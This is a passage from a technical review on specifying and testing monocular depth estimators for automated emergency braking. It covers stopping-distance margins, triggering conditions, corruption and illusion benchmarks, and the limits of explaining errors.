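Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, analyse a similar system, which brakes fully once the estimated distance falls below a threshold. They remark that false alarms might make their vehicle useless but never unsafe. This holds in their example because the road is single-lane and one-way, with stationary obstacles and no other traffic. On a real road, a false alarm can cause a collision when another vehicle is following too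 closely to react, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, put the reaction time of an average driver at 0.6 to 1 second. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the car in front, the gap has to be at least 20 metres, so a needless emergency stop with a gap of 15 metres causes a rear-end collision.

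Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure the two hazards separately. For a phantom object, they calculate the speed that the vehicle would lose through unnecessary braking. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking that avoiding it would have required at any moment. If the obstacle is stationary and $R$ metres away, that braking is

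$$a_{\text{required}} = \frac{v^2}{2(R - v\tau)}$$

In the example, $R$ is 30.9 metres when braking is triggered, so the car would need to decelerate at 9.6 m/s² but can manage only 7 m/s². With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues use, the required deceleration would be 8.0 m/s², so any comparison of such figures must include the delay.

In one recording, a phantom object remained ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the accumulated loss of speed was 7.2 m/s. Across two driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of the perception errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. They recommend the measures for sorting recorded errors but not as a substitute for closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's reaction changes what happens next.

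A limit on depth error therefore needs separate upper and lower bounds on the ratio of estimated to true distance. Errors in other quantities can also be more dangerous in one direction. According to *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), when a vehicle calculates its safe distance from a moving leader, the critical error is to underestimate the leader's tyre friction, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance than expected. The function also needs the closing speed, and errors in that speed arise from changes in depth between frames.

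### How often the error may exceed the limit

No estimator will stay within the limit on every approach, so the specification also has to state how often the estimator may exceed it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues derive this frequency from a target for the whole vehicle. Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres, and the car meets fewer than one stationary object per 100 kilometres. The car meets at most 1,000 objects in 100,000 kilometres, so the system meets the target if it fails to brake in time on fewer than one approach in 1,000.

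In the example, an approach fails if every estimate stays above 43.6 metres while the true distance falls from 43.6 to 38.6. At ten estimates per second, the function receives at least two estimates in this stretch. If each failed once in 1,000 approaches and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in a million. Vaicenavicius and colleagues reject this calculation because successive images show nearly the same scene, so the same mistake may affect all of them. They use a bound that holds even then. With $D_j$ for the $j$-th estimate in the stretch and $c$ for the braking threshold, it is

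$$P(\text{collision}) \le \min_j P(D_j > c)$$

The probability of a collision is no higher than the failure probability of the most reliable single estimate. Developers gain nothing from repeated estimates unless they can show that the errors are at least partly independent.

The number of objects and the failure probability are both uncertain. If each stays below its stated bound with 95 per cent confidence, the conclusion holds with only 90 per cent confidence. Vaicenavicius and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration, and showing that a real estimator meets such a frequency requires a separate statistical argument.

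### Finding the triggering conditions

ISO 21448 recommends methods for finding triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach applied several of them to a trajectory planner, the software that computes a vehicle's path. They examined the ODD, the system architecture, the algorithm, extreme parameter values and conditions known from similar systems. They listed about forty triggering conditions, including wrong-way drivers, side wind and suddenly disappearing lane markings. There were too many combinations of extreme values to simulate, so they proposed testing only pairs. Many of the conditions are still only suspected, and simulations or road tests would have to confirm them.

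For a depth estimator, analysts can also ask what would make each visual cue misleading. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a thesis, mentions that Volvo's system for detecting large animals failed on kangaroos because of the way they move. A hopping animal might also mislead a depth estimator that uses the road-plane cue. If the animal's feet are half a metre above the road at a distance of 30 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 metres shows them 33 pixels below the horizon, instead of the 50 pixels expected for feet on the road. The road-plane formula then gives a distance of 45 metres.

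**Camera noise factors.** Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose starting from the camera. Their table lists 22 factors in five groups:

- manufacturing variation, such as a misaligned lens
- ageing, such as a loosened mounting
- use, such as scratches and dirt
- the environment, such as low light and sensor saturation
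- interaction with the rest of the vehicle, such as distortion by the windscreen

Each factor has two or three states, such as normal, low and high. Experts note which factors occur together, and a program lists the remaining combinations within each group. The five lists contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations.

That makes 252 in total, but combining the groups would give about 81 million. A scratched lens is in the use group and sensor saturation is in the environment group, so none of the lists contains a scratched lens in low sun. The table also omits fog and rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude factors that affect only the frame rate because these do not alter the image. Analysts would have to include them for a braking function, because at ten images per second each lost image adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

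In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system could fail. They score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. *FMEA-Based Safety Analysis of Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pandya, Siddalingaswamy and Singh, 2025) applies the method to a single four-way urban intersection in daylight. Distance errors and missed detections received the highest risk priority numbers, and the most critical failure modes occurred as the vehicle entered the intersection.

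The study justifies testing distance accuracy at the entry to similar intersections by day. Its one scenario includes no night, rain or motorway driving, so it cannot rank the risks of those conditions. Any safety threshold taken from it applies only to comparable speeds and distances. Risk priority numbers are a poor basis for a limit in metres. A severity of 9 and a likelihood of 2 give the same product as a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 6, although the first failure may be fatal and the second trivial.

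Adee points out that FMEA covers only single failures. It could therefore miss an error that occurs only when the sun is low and the road is wet. A cause tree, in which analysts trace an accident back to combinations of causes, can include both conditions. But analysts usually treat the basic causes as independent, even though bad weather affects the road surface and the light together. Both methods are also limited to the causes and failures that the experts can think of.

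**Bayesian-network search.** Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used recorded data to find conditions that the experts had missed. They studied a lidar system that sometimes failed to detect vehicles. The search had four steps:

1. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows lead from each condition to whatever it influences. Occlusion, reflections and truncation (a vehicle only partly in view) led to missed vehicles, while weather acted through the road surface and the light.
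2. A program learned the probabilities in the network from 80 per cent of the data.
3. In the other 20 per cent, it looked for outcomes that were improbable according to the network, such as a missed vehicle in plain view. It flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its outcomes were among the rarest 5 per cent.
4. The experts examined the flagged scenes, suggested new conditions, added them to the network and repeated the test. If a new condition explained some of the odd outcomes, the program flagged fewer scenes.

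The program flagged 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. In the run on missed vehicles, the experts suggested a new condition for 33 flagged scenes and found none in 29. Adding traffic density cut the number of flagged scenes by about 25 per cent, so the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. They rejected vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving), which raised the number by 29 per cent. Adding road type (motorway or city) lowered the number by 4 per cent, but they did not decide whether to accept it because the data contained 199,645 motorway points and only 863 urban ones.

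To use this search on a depth estimator, engineers would replace "vehicle missed" with "distance overstated by more than 13 per cent". The search can find only conditions that occur in the recordings, and engineers need labels for a suggested condition before they can test it. A drop in flagged scenes also does not prove that the condition causes the errors. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable might explain the apparent effect of traffic density, and that the network may remain incomplete after many rounds.

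### Accident statistics as weights

Developers also have to decide how much errors on different kinds of object matter. *Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Bader, Eisemann and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Porsche and its engineering subsidiary, bases its weights for each kind of object on accident data. It uses 22,385 accidents with injuries, selected from the German In-Depth Accident Study and classified by what the car had collided with. Other cars accounted for 50 per cent, bicycles for 22, pedestrians for 8, motorcycles for 7, trucks, vans and buses for 4, and poles and trees for 3.

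Their metric is the sum of three errors:

$$L = E_{\text{class}} + E_{\text{feature}} + E_{\text{global}}$$

The last term is the mean absolute error (MAE) over the whole image, in metres. The first adds up the errors of the object classes:

$$E_{\text{class}} = \sum_c w_c\, u_c\, \text{MAE}_c$$

Here $\text{MAE}_c$ is the mean absolute error on the pixels of class $c$, and $w_c$ is the accident share of that class. The distance weight $u_c$ depends on how close the nearest point of each class is to the camera, from 1 for the closest class to 0 for the farthest. $E_{\text{feature}}$ has the same form but uses only pixels around edges and corners, so it reveals blurred outlines.

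Bader and colleagues compared nine models on 1,080 images from GOOSE, a German outdoor and off-road dataset. Metric3D V2 had the best score on the new metric, 11.6, and the lowest MAE, 6.5 metres. The nine models ranked in the same order on the new metric as on plain MAE, except that UniDepth V2 and Depth Anything V2 swapped places. This similarity is expected because plain MAE is one of the new metric's three terms and accounts for more than half of every model's total.

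The metric is more informative about single classes and images. On traffic signs and lights, the model Marigold was seventh by MAE but fourth by the new metric. In one image, Depth Anything V2 had an MAE of 6.0 metres against 3.8 for Metric3D V2, yet it scored slightly better on the new metric, at 29.0 against 30.0. Depth Anything V2 had separated a pole and a car mirror from the background, but Metric3D V2 had not. A braking function may depend on such details, so the metric is useful for finding difficult images.

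Accident shares are questionable as weights, however. They reflect what human drivers hit, whereas a depth estimator may make its worst errors on objects that people rarely hit. All injury accidents count equally, so an error of one metre on a car weighs six times as much as the same error on a pedestrian with the same distance weight, although the pedestrian is far more vulnerable. The shares also describe all German traffic, whereas a function designed for motorways will encounter few cyclists. Bader and colleagues allow users to choose other weights, but in any weighted sum, good results on cars can offset bad ones on pedestrians. Separate limits for each class avoid this, and the accident data can still help decide which classes to test first.

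The distance weight causes another problem. Suppose an image contains only road, a car and a pedestrian, with nearest points at 5, 20 and 35 metres. Their distance weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so a depth error on the pedestrian adds nothing to $E_{\text{class}}$. Yet at 20 m/s, the vehicle carrying the camera would already be too close to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

Finally, like AbsRel and δ1, the metric does not distinguish overestimates of depth from underestimates. Bader and colleagues suggest that overestimates may be more critical on the road, but they leave separate weights for the two to future work. Without those weights, the metric can help compare models but cannot serve as a performance target for braking.

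### Analysing an estimator before the vehicle is known

A supplier often develops a component without knowing the speed, delay or brakes of the vehicles that will use it. Conrad and Schildbach explain that, under ISO 21448, the supplier treats such a component as an element out of context and makes assumptions about how the vehicle will use it, which functional insufficiencies matter and how often they may occur. The supplier documents these assumptions and the triggering conditions it has found, and the vehicle maker later checks whether the assumptions hold in the vehicle.

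Their own planner shows why the check matters. It may treat all the information it receives as current and fully correct when keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Suppose a vehicle maker combines it with a depth estimator whose supplier promises that it will overstate distance by no more than 13 per cent. Both components could meet their specifications, but the vehicle would follow too closely because neither supplier had provided the 5-metre margin. The vehicle maker has to compare the two sets of assumptions to notice this.

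Delay can cause the same kind of mismatch. To prevent oscillations, Conrad and Schildbach made the planner keep the first 200 milliseconds of each planned path. They consider this acceptable because human drivers react more slowly. If these 200 milliseconds were added to the half-second delay in the braking example, however, the car would travel another 4 metres before braking. That would leave only 1 metre of the margin and reduce the tolerable overstatement from 13 to about 2 per cent, even though the estimator had not changed.

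The supplier of a depth estimator should therefore state the maximum speed, total delay, available braking and braking threshold for which it calculated the limit, along with the camera and its mounting tolerances.

### A specification entry

Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend writing each requirement as a required performance together with the exact conditions in which it must hold. The following entry extends that form to the braking example:

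| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Stationary car ahead in the same lane; speed 18 to 20 m/s; daylight, sun more than 20° above the horizon; dry, level road; camera within its mounting tolerances |
| Assumptions of use | Delay of at most 0.5 s, including the wait for the next image; braking of at least 7 m/s²; braking threshold at an estimated 43.6 m |
| Bounded quantity | Ratio of estimated to true distance, both from the front bumper to the rear of the stationary car; the estimate is the median over the car's pixels |
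| Limit | At most 1.13 at true distances from 38.6 to 43.6 m; at least 0.8 at true distances above 54.5 m |
| Permitted frequency of exceedance | Upper limit: fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. Lower limit: fewer than one needless braking per 10,000 km |
| Detection of leaving the condition | Wheel-speed sensors; rain sensor; sun position calculated from time, place and heading; check of the camera's pitch; run-time monitor for unfamiliar images |
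| Response | Use the radar distance; if there is none, switch the function off and warn the driver |

The bumper appears in the entry because the camera usually sits behind the windscreen. If the camera is 2 metres behind the bumper and the software ignores this offset, the car loses 2 of its 5 metres of margin.

The lower limit begins at 54.5 metres because a ratio of 0.8 at that distance gives an estimate of 43.6 metres, the braking threshold. Farther away, the estimator could understate distance by more without triggering the brakes, and at 87 metres a ratio just above 0.5 would be acceptable. Between 43.6 and 54.5 metres, the entry allows early braking.

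The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the illustrative target of Vaicenavicius and colleagues. The 20 degrees and the rate of needless braking are placeholders. The first would have to come from experiments, and the vehicle maker would set the second according to the risk of rear-end collisions.

The response also has to come in time. Suppose low sun begins to dazzle the camera 50 metres before the obstacle and the car has no radar. Even if the warning is immediate, a driver who takes one second to react starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle and needs 28.6 metres to stop. The car therefore hits the obstacle if the system takes more than 0.07 seconds to detect the glare and issue the warning.

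The structure of the entry could also suit drones and mobile robots, but there is less evidence for this. Shahbeigi and colleagues address robots as well as vehicles, and cite work that applied situation coverage, the method behind their lists of combinations, to a drone in a mine. That work supports listing the conditions systematically but provides no limit on depth error. The stopping-distance formula applies to any machine that brakes in a straight line. A drone that flies at 5 m/s, reacts after 0.3 seconds and slows by 4 m/s², for example, needs 4.6 metres to stop. However, a drone's camera has no fixed height above the ground, and its developers would need a different safe response because a drone cannot simply stop and switch off in the air.

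## Controlled experiments: changing the image and measuring the error

A hazard analysis produces a list of suspected triggering conditions, which controlled experiments can test one at a time. A researcher changes one thing in an image, such as the position of a car or the amount of light, runs the estimator on both versions and compares the depth maps. Since nothing else differs, any difference in depth comes from the change. Researchers can rarely isolate one cause in recordings from the road, because the light, road surface and traffic also change when rain starts. However, an edited image may not look like anything a real camera would record.

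### Moving and resizing a car

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) tested four early convolutional networks on KITTI images to find out whether the estimated distance of a car depended on its apparent size or on the road-plane cue, which is how far below the horizon its tyres appear.

In one experiment, researchers cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty lanes in others. To imitate a car twice as far away, they halved its size and moved it up the image until its tyres were half as far from the horizon, as the pinhole relation requires. They did this for distances from 1 to 3 times the original, in steps of 0.1. In a second set of images they moved the car without resizing it, and in a third they resized it without moving it.

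When position and size changed together, three of the four networks gave roughly the right relative distance, and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, the estimates still followed it, but with more scatter and some bias. When only the size changed, none of the four networks' estimates changed.

This answer is defensible, because shrinking a car to half size in the image while keeping its tyres in place makes it look like a car half as large at the original distance. But a network that estimates distance this way needs the horizon's position, so the next experiment tested camera pitch.

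To imitate pitch, the researchers cropped each image at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which corresponds to 2 or 3 degrees. They then found the horizon implied by each depth map by fitting a line to the road. In MonoDepth's depth maps, the horizon moved only 0.71 times as far as in the image. In unaltered KITTI images, where the pitch comes from the car's suspension, the figure was 0.60. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated roll. The estimated distances of obstacles changed with the crop, although cropping does not change how far an obstacle is from the horizon in the image.

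This rough calculation uses the camera from the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.5 metres, and a car 40 metres ahead. A nose-down pitch of 1 degree shifts the image by 17.5 pixels. If the network corrects 71 per cent of the shift and the rest affects the car in full, a 5-pixel error remains and the estimated distance is about 46 metres. This is 16 per cent too far, more than the 13 per cent that the braking function tolerates at 20 m/s.

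The networks also missed objects. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road did not reliably appear in the depth map, which showed flat road in their place. In a preprint that covers only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon looked for the reason:

- Removing all colour raised AbsRel only from 0.124 to 0.130.
- Painting every object in the flat average colour of its class raised AbsRel to 0.244.
- A car reduced to its bottom and side edges still appeared almost complete.
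- With a dark shadow painted underneath, the dog and the fridge appeared, though the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

An obstacle without a dark edge where it meets the road is therefore a suspected triggering condition for this network. It is serious because a braking function can't respond to an obstacle missing from the depth map. A handful of pasted objects is not enough to establish how often this would happen.

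### Repeating the test on newer networks

A 2023 blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeats the experiments on DPT, one of the first depth estimators based on a vision transformer. The point where the car meets the road was still an important cue, but DPT depended on it less than MonoDepth did. Apparent size contributed to DPT's accuracy but was not enough on its own for either network. DPT also followed changes in pitch more closely and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow. When the lower part of the car was missing, both networks placed the rest 2 to 4 metres too far away.

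DPT was trained on a mixture of datasets from many cameras before being fine-tuned on KITTI, whereas MonoDepth was trained only on KITTI. The blog post acknowledges that this variety, rather than the transformer, may explain the improvement. If so, the estimator's specification should include the range of camera positions in its training data.

A published repetition on Metric3D-v2, UniDepthV2 or MoGe-2 is hard to find. Some recent work covers parts of the question:

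- *AerialMetric* (2026) varies the altitude, pitch and field of view of drone images one at a time. Existing estimators lost much of their accuracy when the camera pointed straight down, with no horizon in view, and their scale drifted severely as the altitude rose to 120 metres. A version of MoGe-2 adapted to aerial images remained stable.
- Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, generate three-dimensional scenes by computer and change the objects, camera, materials or lighting. This avoids the seams and wrong shadows of pasted cars.
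- *DepthCues* (2024) reports a strong correlation, across large vision models, between sensitivity to human depth cues and accuracy in depth estimation. A correlation across models doesn't reveal which cue a given estimator uses.
- *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets apparent size against vertical position in rendered scenes, but the models it tests answer questions about images and do not produce depth maps.

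The drone results indicate that estimators trained on large mixtures of datasets are still sensitive to camera pose. A supplier cannot use these results to set a pitch tolerance for a car, because a car's camera looks along the road. It would have to repeat the cropping and pasting tests on its own estimator. Those tests require little more than a set of road images and image-editing software.

### Eighteen corruptions

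In *RoboDepth*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023) degraded the whole image, whereas Van Dijk and de Croon changed the contents of the scene. *RoboDepth* applied 18 corruptions to KITTI images at five severity levels, and 15 of them to the indoor images of NYU Depth v2 at four levels. The study tested 42 estimators, 32 on outdoor images and 10 on indoor images.

Their basic score, the depth estimation error (DEE), combines the two usual measures:

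$$\text{DEE} = \frac{\text{AbsRel} - \delta_1 + 1}{2}$$

A perfect depth map has a DEE of 0. The four-pixel example from the first section, with an AbsRel of 0.16 and a δ1 of 0.75, has a DEE of about 0.21. Kong and colleagues use two further scores to summarise the effect of the corruptions. To calculate the mean corruption error, they add up a model's DEE over the levels of each corruption, divide by the total for a baseline model, and average over the corruptions. A value below 100 per cent is better than the baseline. The mean resilience rate is the share of a model's original accuracy that it keeps on the corrupted images, where accuracy is 1 − DEE.

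A high resilience rate is not enough for safety. One indoor model kept 92.5 per cent of its accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 85.8 per cent for the baseline, but its average error on those images was 0.42, compared with the baseline's 0.24. It had less accuracy to lose because its error on clean images was already about 0.37.

The next table gives the average error by group for MonoDepth2 (the outdoor baseline) and a high-resolution version of MonoViT, a transformer-based model that had the lowest corruption error in the outdoor test. Their resilience rates imply errors of about 0.12 and 0.09, respectively, on clean images.

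| Group | Corruptions | MonoDepth2 | MonoViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Brightness, darkness, fog, frost, snow, contrast | 0.257 | 0.177 |
| Sensor and movement | Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; elastic distortion; colour quantisation | 0.204 | 0.150 |
| Data and processing | Gaussian, impulse, shot and high-sensitivity noise; pixelation; JPEG compression | 0.307 | 0.234 |

The data and processing group caused the largest average error in 29 of the 32 outdoor entries. Noise was responsible, since compression caused little error. Noise is a realistic concern for vehicles because cameras amplify it in poor light. Models trained on higher-resolution images tended to do better on noise, but having more parameters did not help.

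Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned MonoDepth2 on corrupted images. This often reduced the error for the corruption used in training, but training on weather or movement corruptions could make other results worse. A developer who adds foggy images to the training data therefore has to repeat the tests for blur and noise.

The outdoor set's 62,730 images are 18 × 5 versions of only 697 photographs. A statistical argument therefore has at most 697 independent units, and fewer if several photographs come from the same drive. Kong and colleagues point out that the set applies each corruption alone. The 18 corruptions also include neither rain nor glare, so the set doesn't cover low sun on a wet road, which would need both together. DEE cannot distinguish overestimates of distance from underestimates, because neither of the two measures it combines can.

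### Simulated and real bad weather

The models in RoboDepth are now old. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for more recent ones in *OpenDepth*. Their own estimator starts from an image-editing model, which can change a picture's style while preserving its layout. They trained it on about 79,000 images, paired with artificially darkened, foggy, snowy or blurred copies, so that it would predict the same depth for both versions. They then tested it on four of the RoboDepth corruptions and on real recordings. The table gives AbsRel in per cent.

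| Test images | Condition | Depth Pro | Depth Anything V2 | OpenDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Unaltered | 6.8 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| KITTI, corrupted | Simulated darkness | 14.5 | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| KITTI, corrupted | Simulated snow | 19.7 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| KITTI, corrupted | Simulated motion blur | 17.0 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| KITTI, corrupted | Simulated Gaussian noise | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| nuScenes | Real night | 21.8 | 20.0 | 14.5 |
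| RobotCar | Real night | 23.7 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| DrivingStereo | Real rain | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| DrivingStereo | Real fog | 10.2 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| DrivingStereo | Real cloud | 15.8 | 15.1 | 12.5 |

Before scoring, Zhang and colleagues fitted a scale and an offset to the measured depth of every image, so none of these figures is an error in metres. Even after this correction, Depth Anything V2's estimates differed from the measured depth by more than a factor of 1.25 for more than a quarter of the pixels in nuScenes at night and almost half of those in RobotCar.

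Zhang and colleagues report no simulated rain or fog and no real snow, so simulated and real conditions can be compared directly only for darkness. The simulation understated both Depth Anything V2's error and OpenDepth's advantage over it. Depth Anything V2's error was about 13 per cent in simulated darkness but 20 to 24 per cent on real night images. OpenDepth's error was, in relative terms, only 3 per cent lower than Depth Anything V2's in simulated darkness but 28 or 29 per cent lower on real night images.

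The first gap has several possible explanations. Uniformly darkening a daytime photograph does not reproduce the headlamps, street lamps and deep shadows of real night scenes. But nuScenes and RobotCar were also recorded in different cities and with different cameras from KITTI, and Zhang and colleagues give no daytime results for them, so the effect of darkness cannot be separated from these other differences. On DrivingStereo, all three models had a larger error under cloud than in fog. Cloud is unlikely to be harder than fog, so differences in the roads or the reference measurements between the recordings probably outweighed the effect of the weather.

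Simulated images did help in training. When Zhang and colleagues added degraded copies to their basic model's training data, the error fell from 18.0 to 16.6 per cent on nuScenes at night and from 10.3 to 9.7 per cent in real fog, with almost no change in rain. Kong and colleagues had earlier taken a similar improvement as a sign that their corruptions were realistic. Their strongest example was Foggy-Cityscapes, which consists of clear photographs with computed fog, so it provides little evidence about real fog.

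For a statement of operating limits, simulated degradation is best used for screening. It can expose a weakness with little effort, such as Depth Pro's error in simulated snow, and show whether a software update has made an estimator more fragile. The statement's figure for night driving has to come from night recordings made with the vehicle's own camera, ideally on roads the developers have also recorded by day.

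### Pictures on flat ground

Unlike corruptions, which remove information from an image, a painting on the road adds false information, because its shading and perspective suggest a hole or a ramp where the surface is flat. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements of this kind. They outlined the painted area in each, excluding any real people or objects on it, and made four crops per photograph that removed part of the surroundings.

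Their two scores need no measured depth. For three neighbouring depths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the second difference is $a - 2b + c$. It is 0 for 10, 11 and 12, where the depth increases evenly, and 2 for 10, 11 and 14, where the slope changes. Large second differences inside the painted area therefore indicate relief that does not exist.

The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures how much relief there is. For photograph $i$, let $\mathbf{t}_i$ hold two numbers, the sums of the largest tenth of the second differences in the full view and in the crop. With $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ for the average over $N$ pairs of views,

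$$\text{DCS} = \lVert \bar{\mathbf{t}} \rVert + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{t}_i \rVert$$

The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the relief depends on the surroundings. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the average second differences of the two views, then

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\lvert \bar{\delta} \rvert + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert\right)$$

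Nguyen and colleagues rescale the depths inside the painted area before computing either score, so neither gives the height of the imagined relief in metres. The CCS compares only amounts, so it would be zero even if the full view produced a pit and the crop produced an equally strong bump somewhere else.

Every model tested produced false relief. The best existing model, a small version of the first Depth Anything, had a DCS of 460. Depth Pro scored 649, the large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and DepthFM scored 2,083. In a control experiment, an image with an illusion scored about 861, and an edited version without the illusion scored 54. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly rendered the painted road as flat in the full image but produced obstacles when only the painted part was visible.

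Nguyen and colleagues then retrained Depth Anything V2 with about 4 million added parameters, roughly 1.2 per cent of the model. The training penalised second differences inside the painted areas and any change from the original model's output elsewhere. The DCS fell by 94 per cent, to 59, and the CCS fell by 87 per cent.

The training penalised nearly the same quantity that the DCS measures, so a large drop was to be expected. A test on another set of illusions, with measured depth, is better evidence, and there AbsRel fell from 0.14 to 0.03. RAFT-Stereo, a stereo method, reached 0.04 without special training, which supports the case for a second source of distance.

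The DCS alone would also be a bad target, because a depth map that is flat everywhere would have a perfect DCS. When the researchers simply fine-tuned the model's encoder, the DCS fell even further, to 28, but the model then identified the nearer of two points only 59 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Their full method scored 96 per cent on the same test.

On the road, false relief mainly causes needless braking. The retraining could introduce the opposite hazard if the model also flattened real relief. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested the retrained model on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, which a developer would have to do before using it in a vehicle. Deliberate attacks on depth models fall under cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434.

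### Testing explanations of errors

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a change to the image and then measured the error, whereas developers usually find an error in a recording and then look for its cause. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such explanations are. They tested eight models on indoor images, fitted each depth map to the measured depth, and marked as a failure every connected area of at least 25 pixels where the two differed by more than a factor of 1.25. The small version of Depth Anything V2 had 6,325 of these areas in 654 images.

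A simple statistical model then assigned a likely cause to each area, such as an object boundary, a thin object, a textureless surface or a reflection. A hand-set rule identified poor lighting, and the program could also assign no cause. Four kinds of test checked the labels.

The boundary label agreed best with the annotations, but a single cue, the share of pixels on a depth edge, agreed equally well. When the researchers accepted predictions that were right within two pixels, only 34 per cent of the failing pixels with this label still failed, so many "boundary failures" were edges in slightly the wrong place. The reflection label worked on NYU Depth v2 but failed on computer-generated images. It had apparently learned to recognise gaps in the depth sensor's readings, which often occur near mirrors and windows but are absent from computer-generated images.

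**Agreement with people.** Five raters, who did not know the program's labels, chose a cause for each of 300 failures. The program's label matched their consensus in 22 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from unrelated labels that occur equally often. Kappa was 0.05, which implies an expected agreement of about 18 per cent, and its confidence interval included zero. The raters also agreed only modestly with each other, so their consensus is an uncertain standard. Three of the five raters wrote the study, and the other two spent about four seconds on each failure.

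If missing texture causes an error, adding texture should reduce it. Ali and colleagues ran four such tests, comparing each labelled area with a control area of similar size, depth and initial error. Without the controls, an edit that reduced error across the whole image would have seemed to confirm any label. Enlarging the image by 50% helped boundary areas more than their controls. Enlarging it for thin objects, adding texture and brightening had no reliable effect. The positive result is exploratory because the researchers changed the controls after an earlier version of the test showed no effect. The three negative results don't rule out the proposed causes, since an edit may not remove the problem it is meant to fix.

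**Value for training.** Giving the labelled boundary areas more weight in training led to higher error on boundaries than giving the same weight to random areas, at all three weights tested.

Another experiment used no labels. The researchers removed the specular (shiny) part of the light from computer-generated scenes. The error fell more in areas that had contained more specular light, which is evidence that it increases depth error in those scenes. The reflection label had missed these areas entirely, so it could not identify this cause.

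All the data came from indoor scenes, so the study does not show which explanations hold on roads. Its methods and its warning about plausible-sounding labels still apply there.

### From a plausible cause to a triggering condition

A plausible cause is therefore not yet an established triggering condition. In the example of the stopped car, an engineer who sees the recording will probably blame the low sun and the wet road. The car may also have been unusually small. To separate these explanations, developers could place the same car 40 metres ahead on a test track and record it with the sun high and low, on dry and on wetted asphalt. The ratios of estimated to true distance below are invented:

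| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Low sun | 1.06 | 1.38 |

In these results, only the combination exceeds the limit of 1.13, so a test of one condition at a time would have missed it. If low sun on a dry road had given a ratio of 1.35, water would not be necessary to exceed the limit, and the specification would have to exclude low sun in general. If all four cells had given ratios near 1.38, the two conditions would probably not be the cause, and the next step would be to repeat the test with a car of ordinary size.

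With further recordings at several sun elevations, the developers could then replace the 20-degree placeholder in the specification entry with a measured boundary. They also have to run the braking function on the resulting estimates to check whether the errors lead to late braking. They need tests with other cars and roads before they can generalise beyond one car on one track.

Until then, the specification should list the condition as suspected. The same applies to conditions found by searching recorded data, such as the traffic density that Adee and colleagues accepted as a triggering condition for missed vehicles. Developers can still exclude a suspected condition from the operating limits as a precaution, but they cannot claim on that evidence that they have found the cause, or that the estimator is safe when the condition is absent.

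## Tests on unfamiliar datasets with measured depth

Researchers use zero-shot tests on unedited images to measure how often an estimator fails on ordinary images. They compare its output with depth that a laser scanner, lidar or other sensor measured from the same position. Controlled experiments can link an error to a cause, but they cannot establish how often it fails on such images.

The researchers project the measured points into the image and exclude pixels without a valid measurement from the score. They then run the estimator, with or without the camera intrinsics, and calculate the error for each image.

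### What alignment removes

Many studies align the prediction with the measurements before scoring, so the score reflects only structure. A vehicle on the road has no measured depth map to align with.

Jiang and colleagues scored the same predictions before and after alignment. On DIODE, a set of laser-scanned indoor and outdoor scenes, Metric3D-v2 had an $s^*$ of about 0.68 in almost every image, so it would place a wall 10 metres away at nearly 15 metres. Its average δ1 there was 0.02 before alignment. Over all seven datasets in the study, its δ1 rose from 0.739, one of the lowest of any model, to 0.978 after alignment, the highest.

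### Failure rates behind the averages
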